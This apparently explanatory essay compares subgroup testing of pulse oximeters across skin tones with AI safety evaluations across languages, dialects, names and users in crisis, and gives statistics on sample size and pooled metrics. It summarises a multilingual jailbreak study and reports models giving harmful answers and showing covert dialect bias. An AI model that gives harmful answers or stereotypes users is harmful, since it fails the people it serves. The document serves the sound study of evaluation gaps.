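The ratings also put some people in the wrong order. At least one volunteer in the lighter half of the scale, types I to III, had a darker forehead than someone rated as type VI, the darkest. Forehead ITA went as low as −23.2° among types I to III and as high as −15.3° among type VI. Type III alone included foreheads in four ITA categories, from light to brown.

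Mislabeling of this kind makes a subgroup failure harder to see. Suppose an oximeter reads 3 points too high in people with dark skin and is correct in everyone else. If half of the people in the "dark" group really have medium skin, the test still includes people affected by the failure, but the group's average error is only 1.5 points.

Leeb and colleagues had too few volunteers with an ITA below −30° to compare accuracy using that cutoff, so they divided everyone into thirds. This placed people with an ITA just below 2° in the darkest third. Even so, most devices were less accurate in the darkest third than in the lightest. Five of the 11 exceeded FDA's 3% limit for ARMS overall, including two of the four that FDA had cleared. The researchers acknowledge that the study, which they sized to follow the existing rules, was too small to measure the effect of pigment with confidence.

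The usual ITA cutoffs are based on a 1991 study that included only White participants, and later researchers added the cutoff at −30° without revising the others. Burrow, Jakachira and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*, call ITA a simplified proxy for skin color because one angle can correspond to many visible colors. One of their four volunteers had an ITA of −53° (very dark) on the back of a finger and 14° (fair) on the palm side of the same finger.

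A clip-on oximeter shines its light through both sides of the finger, and researchers haven't settled which skin tone measurement matters most. The nail bed contains little melanin, but light scatters inside the finger and probably passes through the darker skin around the nail. This may help explain why the Brazilian team's estimates changed direction when it measured the fingertip instead of the back of the hand. The choice may matter less for recruitment. In the San Francisco study, volunteers with darker foreheads usually had darker fingers too, so a laboratory that recruits people with a wide range of forehead skin tones should also get a wide range on the finger.

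*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports tests of 34 oximeters on healthy adults and a simulation that repeatedly drew different groups from those adults. Eighteen of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the group. Only 11 read higher in dark skin than in light skin, so a better sample would show that some devices don't have this bias as well as reveal it in others.

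### Which users the test prompts stand for

A behavior evaluation has no volunteers, but its prompts represent certain users. Language is the easiest characteristic to check. Anthropic's basic safety test for Claude Fable 5.1 uses seven languages that span several writing systems, a far wider sample than two people in ten. The test omits Spanish, Portuguese, Bengali, Indonesian and Swahili, which together have more than a billion speakers, and the published rate combines the results for all seven tested languages.

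Developers have been readier to publish results by language for knowledge tests than for safety tests. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives separate scores for each language, including Swahili and Yoruba, on a translated knowledge test, but it divides results on disallowed content by the kind of content. Anthropic likewise lists multilingual work among the capabilities it tested in Claude Opus 5. A developer that can score a model's knowledge in Yoruba could also report how often the model gives harmful answers in that language.

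Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro included a single figure for multilingual safety, which compared the model with its predecessor across several languages combined. Such a figure can show that safety outside English improved on average, but not whether it improved in German and worsened in Thai.

Other characteristics of users are harder to find in the results. In one 2026 system card, Anthropic groups its safeguards tests by kind of harm, under harmful requests, child safety, mental health, and bias and integrity. Within mental health, it tests suicide and self-harm separately from disordered eating. This grouping helps identify dangerous subjects, but a model could handle disordered eating well with adults and badly with teenagers, and a single result for disordered eating wouldn't show the difference.

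"Child safety" can refer to tests of whether a model refuses to help someone harm a child or tests of how it talks to a 13-year-old. A good result on one kind of test is no evidence about the other.

A prompt that doesn't describe its author still usually represents someone who writes standard, fluent sentences and states the request clearly. People with limited literacy, people writing in a second language and people in the middle of a crisis don't write that way. Simulated users may make this worse, because a Claude model playing a user probably writes as fluently as it normally does unless its persona specifies otherwise.

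Some evaluations are broader, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages that doctors helped to write and score. OpenAI reports HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra. But a broad sample helps only if someone looks at the groups separately. Many of the languages could have only a few conversations each, and the overall score would barely change if the model failed in one of them.

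### Safety gaps between languages

The neglect of other languages begins in the research that developers draw on. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even widely spoken languages received little attention. Researchers usually studied languages other than English as part of a multilingual set and seldom examined one alone. Many papers covered only English without stating it, much as an oximeter study might describe its volunteers only as healthy adults.

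An earlier experiment had shown that such gaps can affect people who don't intend to misuse a model. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) translated harmful requests into nine languages and sent them to ChatGPT and GPT-4. In one part of the study, they added no text designed to defeat the models' safeguards, so only the language changed. Harmful answers were about three times as likely in languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Swahili, as in languages with a lot of it. Both models are now several generations old, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about current products.

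A safety gap can affect a single subject in one language. Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, tested ten models with 15,000 prompts in each of five European languages. All five languages have plenty of training data, yet the models were inconsistent across languages and subjects. One Llama model gave many unsafe answers about tax crime in Italian but not in the other four languages. Averaging across all subjects in Italian, or across all languages for tax crime, would dilute this failure.

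Government institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have since jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore led the exercise, and the results were published in June 2025. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around safeguards. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, by an amount that depended on the language and the kind of harm.

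This is better evidence than a developer's pooled rate, because people who spoke each language helped to check the answers. But it covers only two models, both already behind the best commercial ones. The institutes also found that model graders were less reliable in some languages than in others. Part of a measured gap can therefore come from grader error, and a grader that misses harmful answers in Telugu could hide a real gap.

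Translation also raises a labeling problem. A prompt translated from English into Telugu counts as Telugu, but it may still describe an American situation with American institutions, and a Telugu speaker might never ask it. The institutes concluded that translators needed to adapt prompts to local circumstances. A language label can also cover a lot of variation, as a racial label does. Prompts in Modern Standard Arabic would count as Arabic, although people use that form mainly in formal writing and speak regional varieties that differ widely from one another.

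### Stated identity, names and dialect

Testers who want to know how a model treats a group must indicate the group in the prompt. They can state it, imply it with a name, or write the way members of the group often write. These methods can give different, even opposite, results.

The best-known demonstration is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It compared African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with standard American English. One set of texts consisted of pairs that had the same meaning and differed only in dialect. The researchers gave the texts to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked what the writer of each text was like, without mentioning race.

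The models associated speakers of African American English with strongly negative adjectives and matched them with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical criminal trial where the only evidence was a sample of the defendant's language, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

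When the researchers asked the same models about Black people explicitly, the associations were much more positive. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, had reduced the stereotypes that appeared when race was stated but not those that appeared with dialect. A developer that tested only with stated race would have seen the training succeed, because the test measured the behavior that the training had improved.

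The experiment is limited as evidence about users because the models judged a stranger from a short text, and nobody was asking them for help. Courts don't use chatbots this way either. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to ordinary use. They sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and Scottish English, and asked native speakers to rate the replies. The raters found more stereotyping, condescension and signs of misunderstanding in replies to the non-standard varieties. GPT-4's replies were warmer and showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's. But when the researchers asked the models to imitate the user's variety, the replies showed less understanding and contained more stereotypes.

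The problem persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared standard German with several regional dialects. Every model tested attached negative traits to dialect speakers and made less favorable decisions about them. The models showed more bias when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when the text was written in it, the reverse of the American result.

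One possible explanation is that developers have trained their models hard against negative statements about race and much less against negative statements about people from rural Bavaria. Testers can't assume that either method is more sensitive, so they need to try both. A reassuring result with stated identity is weak evidence about dialect, and vice versa. The models in all three studies are older than those on sale now, so the size of either effect in current models is uncertain.

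### A test based on users' names

OpenAI has tried to measure fairness toward the user directly. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied whether ChatGPT gives different answers to people with different names. ChatGPT can know a user's name because the user mentioned it or saved it in the settings. The researchers generated answers to the same real requests with different names attached. They chose names that Americans associate with women or men, and with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people.

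Human reviewers couldn't read millions of private conversations, so the researchers had another language model compare the answers and look for harmful stereotypes. They checked its judgments against human raters' judgments on public prompts. The model agreed with the raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones, so the results on race are less certain.

The researchers found no difference in overall answer quality. Where the name did change an answer, fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The rate was highest in an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. In one example, a request for simple "ECE" projects produced suggestions in early childhood education when the name was Jessica and in electrical and computer engineering when it was William. Each answer is reasonable on its own, so a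 grader that saw only one would have had no reason to object.

This design lets testers change the name given to the model and keep everything else identical. Oximeter researchers can't change only a volunteer's skin color, so a comparison of two groups of volunteers always includes other differences between them. The requests also came from real users, so they reflected what people ask for more closely than a policy expert's list would.

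But holding everything else constant also removes part of what the test is meant to find. A person's name tends to correlate with the dialect they write in, the questions they ask and how much they explain. If a model serves some group worse because it misunderstands their phrasing, swapping the name on someone else's message won't reveal it. The study was also limited to English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and a first name is a poor indicator of disability or religion. Its low rates are good evidence that names alone had little harmful effect on those models' responses, but much weaker evidence that the models served people with those names equally well.

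### Cheap prompts and uncertain labels

AI tests also leave out groups, but developers have much less excuse than oximeter manufacturers. Each additional volunteer in a desaturation study must have a catheter placed in an artery and breathe air with dangerously little oxygen while a doctor controls the gases. The ring study took two days, and each participant received $200, in addition to the laboratory's own costs. Running another thousand prompts costs little by comparison. A developer still has to pay translators, people who know the dialect, and graders who can judge the answers, but it doesn't have to put anyone at risk. It can also reuse the prompts on every later model, whereas an oximeter manufacturer must recruit volunteers again.

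The developer therefore largely chooses both the sample and what to report. Anthropic already has prompts in seven languages, so it could publish a rate for each alongside the pooled rate without running new tests. Adding Spanish or Bengali would cost more, but far less than adding a comparable group of volunteers.

Labeling is the harder part to fix. Oximeter researchers could improve on the label "dark" by measuring skin color with an instrument, and that measurement is closely related to the physical cause of the error. No instrument measures how much a prompt resembles the messages of a 78-year-old or of someone with dyslexia. A tester who invents such messages may produce a caricature, and a model that handles the caricature well may still fail the real person. Real conversations avoid that problem, but developers often don't know who wrote them, and asking users for their age, race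 or health would create a privacy risk. Members of the groups could write the test messages themselves, with consent, which would bring back some of the expense of recruiting volunteers without the physical danger of oximeter tests.

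## How many test cases a small group needs

A test can include a group, label its members correctly, and still miss a failure that affects some of them. The few members tested may not include anyone affected, or the failures may be too rare to distinguish from chance. Both risks depend on the number of independent cases from the group, which can be far smaller than the reported total suggests.

### Two volunteers

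A typical manufacturer could meet FDA's 2013 recommendation by testing an oximeter on only two darkly pigmented volunteers. Suppose the device reads dangerously high in one of every four dark-skinned wearers, perhaps those who also have weak circulation in the fingers, and works well in the other three. If the two volunteers are chosen at random, the chance that it works well in both, and that the manufacturer therefore misses the problem, is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%.

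A study would need 11 dark-skinned volunteers to have a 95% chance of including at least one person with the error. Finding no error in two volunteers rules out very little, because even if the error affected 77% of dark-skinned wearers, both volunteers would be unaffected about 5% of the time.

The hospital studies found that errors vary widely among people with dark skin, so the errors in two volunteers don't reliably predict the errors in everyone else. If the error were the same in everyone with dark skin, it would be easier to find, because both volunteers would have it.

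### Why repeated readings add little

Two volunteers who give 20 readings each supply 40 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2, but these provide less information than one pair from each of 40 people, because all the readings from one finger share its skin, shape and circulation. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this overlap as the share of the variation in error that comes from differences between people rather than between readings from the same person. If ρ is 0, every reading adds new information, whereas if ρ is 1, further readings from the same person add none.

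With m readings per person, the loss of information is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of readings by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent readings. With 20 readings per person and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 40 readings from two people are equivalent to about four independent ones. More readings from the same two people would barely help, because the equivalent number for two people can never exceed 2/ρ, which is four here. A single reading from a third volunteer would add more information than another thousand from the first two.

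If errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, 40 independent readings would give the average error to within about 0.9 points either way, but 40 readings from these two people give it only to within about 3 points. The 0.5 is illustrative, and the real figure depends on the device and the volunteers. In its 2025 draft, FDA recommends an average of 20 to 24 pairs per person and no more than 30, so a manufacturer can't reach the required total by taking more blood samples from a few people.

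AI tests have the same problem when their questions come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on Anthropic's models. One mathematics test has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error, so they gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

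Simulated users also produce families of related test cases. A tester who needs more conversations from some group can run one persona 20 times or ask a model to paraphrase its messages, but every version keeps the same situation and much the same character. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) studied a different setting, where models supplied starting assumptions for statistical analyses, and found that errors were as strongly correlated across paraphrases as across repeats of a single prompt.

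Running the same safety prompt repeatedly also tends to give the same result. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on each model and saw no failure in 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs, while several prompts produced a failure every time. Using different models to play the users may add less variety than a tester would expect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that different models gave fairly similar answers when they posed as survey respondents.

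Anthropic's test on influence operations ran ten conversations per scenario. If ρ were 0.3, its 160 conversations would give about as much information as 43 independent ones. Readers usually can't make this correction with a real value of ρ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found none that reported how strongly the results of related cases were correlated.

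Kaur's main example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts on which the model gave a harmful answer. On one of those four, about half the answers were harmful. The card didn't give the total number of harmful answers, so it didn't show how often a user would receive one.

### Twenty conversations in 2,000

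Suppose a developer runs 2,000 independent test conversations that reflect its user base, and about 20 of them (1%) come from a group in which the model fails 5% of the time. The chance that all 20 go well is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

The overall result wouldn't reveal the problem either. A 5% failure rate in 1% of conversations adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the model fails 1% of the time with everyone else, the margin of error on the overall rate is about 0.4 points either way, eight times what the group adds.

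Separating out the group's results still leaves its failure rate very uncertain. The most likely outcomes are no failures or one failure. One failure in 20 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so the flaw could be minor or disastrous.

If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after a test with no failures. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when someone reports an operation with no complications. Drug safety specialists apply the same rule to subgroups such as age and sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating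 safety signals*.

No failures in 2,000 conversations would put the overall failure rate below about 0.15%. For the group with 20 conversations, the rule gives a limit of 15%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for more than 30 cases, but the exact limit is nearly the same, at 14%. So even if the test finds no failures, the small group could still have a failure in about one of every seven conversations. Lowering the group's limit to 1% would take about 300 conversations with no failures, and a random sample would need about 30,000 conversations to include that many from the group.

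The usual formula for error bars hides this uncertainty. It gives the standard error of a failure rate as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero whenever the sample contains no failures, however small the sample is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

Finding no failures in either of two groups doesn't show that the groups fare equally well. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in comparing models. Two thousand runs of each model typically produced no failures, so they couldn't show whether further training had made failures rarer. The paper's solution is to alter the model so that it fails more often, measure the altered model's failure rate, and use that to estimate the original's. This may help with rare failures generally, but a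 tester would still need suitable prompts from the small group.

### Telling 3% from 1%

Showing that a model treats one group worse than another takes more cases than seeing a single failure. Testers plan for this with power, the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. A common choice is 80% power with a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

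n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false alarm risk. If the model fails 1% of the time in one group and 3% in the other, n is about 770. The table gives n for other failure rates, and the size of a random sample that would contain n people from a group making up 1% of users.

| Failure rate in the small group, against 1% elsewhere | Conversations needed per group | Random sample needed for a 1% group |
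|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,300 | 230,000 |
| 3% | 770 | 77,000 |
| 5% | 285 | 28,500 |
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 |

These figures assume that the conversations are independent and that the two groups are the same size. A test set that included paraphrases of the same conversation would need to be larger. If the developer has enough conversations with other users to know their failure rate almost exactly, it needs only 300 to 400 from the small group to distinguish a 3% failure rate from a 1% rate.

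Widely used safety tests are smaller than this even before anyone divides them by group. Kaur calculates that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, has a 23% chance of detecting that one model fails half as often as another when the higher rate is 1%. Kaur also stresses that such tests are still useful. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a failure, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If a group has only 20 of those prompts, a clean result on them is much weaker evidence about that group.

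Pairing can reduce the number of test cases needed. Testers give the model the same request from two kinds of user and compare the answers request by request, so differences in difficulty between requests cancel out. Miller calculates that when scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third. OpenAI's test with users' names worked this way. Pairing suits traits that testers can change without changing the request, but it is of little use when the user's situation is the reason for the request.

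### Users in crisis

The groups most at risk from a bad answer can be much smaller than 1% of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belonged to more than one of these groups.

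The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these small shares at about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning, out of more than 800 million weekly users. The estimates date from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and user base changed, so they are a rough guide to the present.

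A random sample of 2,000 weekly users would include, on average, one or two people with signs of psychosis or mania, and a quarter of samples would include none. Finding 770 of these users would take a random sample of about 1.1 million, and finding 770 with signs of suicidal planning would take more than 500,000. Sampling messages instead of users is even less efficient, because only about 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania.

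Developers can search their records for these users, but the search will wrongly include others. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag about 630 and wrongly flag nearly 10,000, so 94% of the people in the sample would not have these signs. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If the model does well with the wrongly flagged users, their conversations will hide its failures with the users who do have these signs.

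OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. In October 2025, it tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health and scored it as meeting the company's standards in 92% of them, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI had similar sets for suicide and self-harm and for emotional reliance. If the 1,000 conversations were independent, the 92% would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points. Random sampling could hardly achieve that precision for this group.

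But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new mental health and reliance tests around cases its existing models didn't yet handle ideally. Older models will score badly on cases chosen this way, so the choice of cases may account for part of the rise from 27% to 92%. OpenAI also estimated a 65% fall in unsatisfactory answers in real mental health conversations. That estimate is better evidence of what users experienced, though it depends on the imperfect detector.

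### Quotas and margins

OpenAI's collection of difficult cases is a form of quota, because it fixes the number of cases from a group instead of leaving it to chance. In its draft, FDA does the same for oximeters by asking that each of three skin tone groups make up at least a quarter of the volunteers. In a study of 150 people, that means at least 38 with the darkest skin. If an error affected one in four people in that group, the chance that it would miss all 38 is about 1 in 50,000.

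Quotas distort the overall average, so testers have to weight each group's results by its share of users. Suppose 770 of 2,000 conversations come from the 1% group, which has a failure rate of 5%, and the rest have a rate of 1%. The raw average is about 2.5%, but real users would see failures 1.04% of the time. Quotas also cost money. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reported that stakeholders had asked FDA to justify its larger sample. For AI, the main expense is finding or writing hundreds of realistic conversations that aren't copies of each other.

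In an ordinary comparison, testers assume that groups are equal unless the data show a difference, so a manufacturer that tests very few people is likely to pass. With a non-disparity margin, the largest acceptable gap is set in advance, and the manufacturer must instead show that the real gap is smaller. In the FDA's draft, the difference in bias between any two skin tone groups must be below 3.5 points when SaO2 is between 70 and 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher. The whole confidence interval must meet the limit, so a device tested on too few volunteers is more likely to fail.

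Suppose people's average errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. With two dark-skinned and ten light-skinned volunteers, the margin of error on the difference in bias would be about 3 points, so even an oximeter that worked equally well in both groups couldn't meet the 1.5-point limit. With 38 volunteers in each group, the same oximeter would have roughly an 80% chance of passing that comparison.

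The same method would work for AI models. If a model's true failure rate is 1% in both groups, a test needs about 390 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 2 points. Lowering the limit to 1 point raises that to about 1,550. If the true rates are 2% for one group and 1% for the other, the 2-point limit requires about 2,300, because the real gap is closer to the limit. Someone also has to decide what gap is acceptable, and no calculation can settle that. A 2-point gap matters more in how often a model encourages self-harm than in how often it misunderstands a joke.

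### Testing where the uncertainty is

Testers can adjust the sample size as data come in. FDA suggests that this kind of adaptive study may help when a manufacturer doesn't know how variable the readings will be. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a similar approach for language models. Testers stop testing a prompt once the model's behavior on it is clear, and stop testing a whole group of prompts once the estimate for the group is precise enough. The remaining effort goes to the prompts and groups where the results are still uncertain.

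A tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance and account for repeated checks. A tester who runs an ordinary 5% significance test five times as the data accumulate, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Stopping too soon on good results is also dangerous, because a prompt that causes a failure 10% of the time will give three clean answers in a row 73% of the time.

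Another option is to estimate a small group's failure rate partly from data on the larger groups it belongs to. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew samples of 5,000 hospital records of diabetes patients to test a model that predicted readmission. In one such sample, 2,689 patients were female and 620 were female and over 80, but only six were female, over 80 and Hispanic. A failure rate calculated from six people is almost useless. The researchers' method also uses what the data show about women, older patients and Hispanic patients in general, and adjusts for the specific combination only when the data justify it.

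The shared estimates were much closer to the truth than separate ones, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. But the confidence intervals narrowed by 20% at most, so sharing information can't replace collecting more. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this principle to language models, using results from related areas to steady estimates for areas with few tests.

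Sharing can also hide the failure that testers want to find. One standard method, which Herlihy and colleagues used for comparison, pulls each group's result toward the average, more strongly for smaller groups. Suppose the average failure rate is 2%, true rates typically differ between groups by about 2 points, and a model fails in 3 of 20 conversations with one group. The observed rate is 15%, but the method would estimate about 6%. If the group's true rate is 15%, the adjustment has hidden most of the problem. With 75 failures in 500 conversations, the observed rate would be the same, but the method would estimate about 14%. The method works well when a group resembles the others, but badly when something unusual affects that group alone.

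### When groups multiply

A developer could object that there is no limit to the number of groups it might test. If it makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Combining attributes adds many more groups. Seven languages, five age bands, three genders, six ethnic groups and the presence or absence of a disability give 1,260 combinations, and separating users in crisis from everyone else doubles that to 2,520. At 770 conversations per combination, the test would need nearly two million conversations and would still produce about 126 false alarms if the model treated everyone the same.

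But some combinations, such as teenagers at risk of suicide, are too important to skip. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported a failure in the safeguards meant for this group. Good results for teenagers in general and for suicidal adults wouldn't have shown how well the product worked for suicidal teenagers.

Developers can limit the problem by listing a few groups before the test, choosing those where a failure is plausible or would be especially harmful. This prevents them from searching the results for a gap, or for a reassuring comparison, and then claiming they had planned to look for it. The list doesn't help groups that nobody thought of, and many oximeter makers once overlooked patients with dark skin in this way.

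Testers can also correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest method divides the 5% false-alarm risk by the 20 comparisons, which allows each one a 0.25% risk. Telling a 3% failure rate from a 1% rate then takes about 1,460 conversations per group instead of 770. Without the extra conversations, the correction makes real failures easier to miss.

*PresenceBench* (2026) tests how models adapt to a user's state. Models that had been told the correct policy for adapting had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, compared with 1 in 72 without it. If the policy had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.116), and correcting for the other safety comparisons raised the p-value to 0.579. The paper rightly doesn't claim that the policy caused harm. But the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the result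 doesn't show that the policy was safe either.

Herlihy and colleagues avoid some of these corrections by first running a single test of whether performance varies between groups. In the diabetes data, they found differences in overall accuracy but none in the false negative rate, the share of readmitted patients whom the model failed to flag. They concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the false negative rate differed between groups, not that it was equal.

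A computer can search test results for clusters of failures in groups that nobody named in advance, as long as testers treat what it finds as a lead to check. If a model fails 2% of the time in each of 1,000 groups, and each group has 20 conversations, about seven groups will have three or more failures by chance alone, an apparent failure rate of at least 15%. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), which looks for subgroups in health data, warns that separate estimates exaggerate differences in small groups. It shares information across groups to screen the candidates, then fixes the selection before evaluating it on other people.

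An AI developer could retest each of the seven suspicious groups with 200 new conversations, or 1,400 in all. A group with the ordinary 2% failure rate would have about four failures, and one with a true rate of 15% would have about 30. The conversations would have to be newly written, because rerunning the original 20 would mostly repeat whatever made the groups look bad.

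## Pass marks that average over everyone

A pass mark that combines a group's results with everyone else's can fail to protect that group, even when the group is well sampled. The main pass mark for oximeters, ARMS, pools all groups and treats readings that are too high the same as readings that are too low. It also gives an error the same weight whether or not it would change a doctor's decision. Many overall scores for AI models have at least one of these weaknesses.

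### What a 3% limit allows

Testers calculate ARMS by squaring the error of each reading, averaging the squares and taking the square root:

ARMS = √(mean of (SpO2 − SaO2)²) = √(bias² + SD²).

SD is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. The second form follows from the first because each error is the bias plus a deviation from it. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and a cross term, which averages to zero because the deviations average to zero.

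Suppose an oximeter has no bias in people with light skin but reads 2 points too high on average in people with dark skin, and its errors have an SD of 2 points in both groups. Its ARMS is 2.0 in light skin and √(4 + 4), or 2.8, in dark skin, so it passes a 3% limit in both groups. If 20% of the volunteers in a study have dark skin, the average squared error is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8, and the pooled ARMS is 2.2.

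When a patient's true saturation is 88%, the oximeter shows a reassuring 92% or more if its error is at least +4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens 2.3% of the time in patients with light skin, for whom +4 points is two standard deviations above the average error, and 15.9% of the time in patients with dark skin, for whom it is only one. The table also includes the opposite mistake, a reading below 92% when true saturation is a healthy 95%.

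| | Light skin | Dark skin | Pooled, 20% dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMS | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Reads 92% or more at a true 88% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| Reads below 92% at a true 95% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Pooling can hide a larger bias than the one in this example. Because dark-skinned volunteers supply only a fifth of the readings, their bias could rise to almost 5 points before the pooled ARMS reached 3%. With a bias that large, about 69% of dark-skinned patients with a true saturation of 88% would get a reading of 92% or more. Calculating ARMS separately for each group would catch a bias of 5 points, but not the 2-point bias in the table.

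Separate figures don't reveal the smaller bias, partly because squaring removes the direction of the error. An oximeter with a bias of −2 and an SD of 2 would read 92% or higher for only 0.1% of patients whose true saturation is 88%. A third oximeter, with no bias and an SD of 2.8, would do so for 7.9% of them. All three have an ARMS of 2.8, yet the most dangerous one misses more than 100 times as many of these patients as the safest.

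ARMS also doesn't account for the threshold at which doctors act. A 4-point error at a true saturation of 75%, where either value signals an emergency, counts the same as a 4-point error at 88%, which can leave a patient untreated.

When an oximeter's error changes with oxygen level, two groups can even have the same ARMS. Suppose half the readings come from high saturations and half from low ones. On light skin, the oximeter reads 1.5 points too low at high saturations and 0.5 points too high at low ones. Dark skin adds 1 point to every reading, so the average errors become −0.5 and +1.5. With an SD of 2 points around these averages, the ARMS is 2.3 in both groups. But at a true saturation of 88%, the oximeter reads 92% or higher for 4.0% of light-skinned patients and 10.6% of dark-skinned patients.

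### The EXAKT study

A large English study found this pattern in real oximeters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the National Health Service (NHS) supplied fingertip oximeters to people at home. It told them to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or lower. Daniel Martin and colleagues tested five of these models in the EXAKT study ("exploring pulse oximeter accuracy across skin tones"), published in *The BMJ* in January 2026 as *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*.

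The researchers recruited 903 critically ill adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024. Staff put up to two of the home oximeters on each patient's fingers, recorded the readings, and immediately drew blood from a catheter already in the artery. This gave 11,018 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 values. The researchers measured skin color on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer and calculated the individual typology angle (ITA). They deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin than a random sample would contain, and half of the patients had brown or dark skin.

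The readings were nearly simultaneous, skin color was measured, and the blood analyzers reported functional saturation, as oximeters do. Each of these avoids a problem in the earlier hospital studies.

Martin and colleagues compared a typical patient with dark skin (an ITA of −44°) with a typical patient with light skin (46°). At the same true saturation, the five oximeters read between 0.6 and 1.5 points higher in dark skin. ARMS showed no consistent pattern across skin tones, because it depended mainly on the scatter of the readings. If the SD is 3 points, adding a bias of 1 point raises ARMS only from 3.0 to 3.2. The upward shift in dark skin also made readings more accurate at high saturations, where all five oximeters read too low, and less accurate at low saturations, where they read too high.

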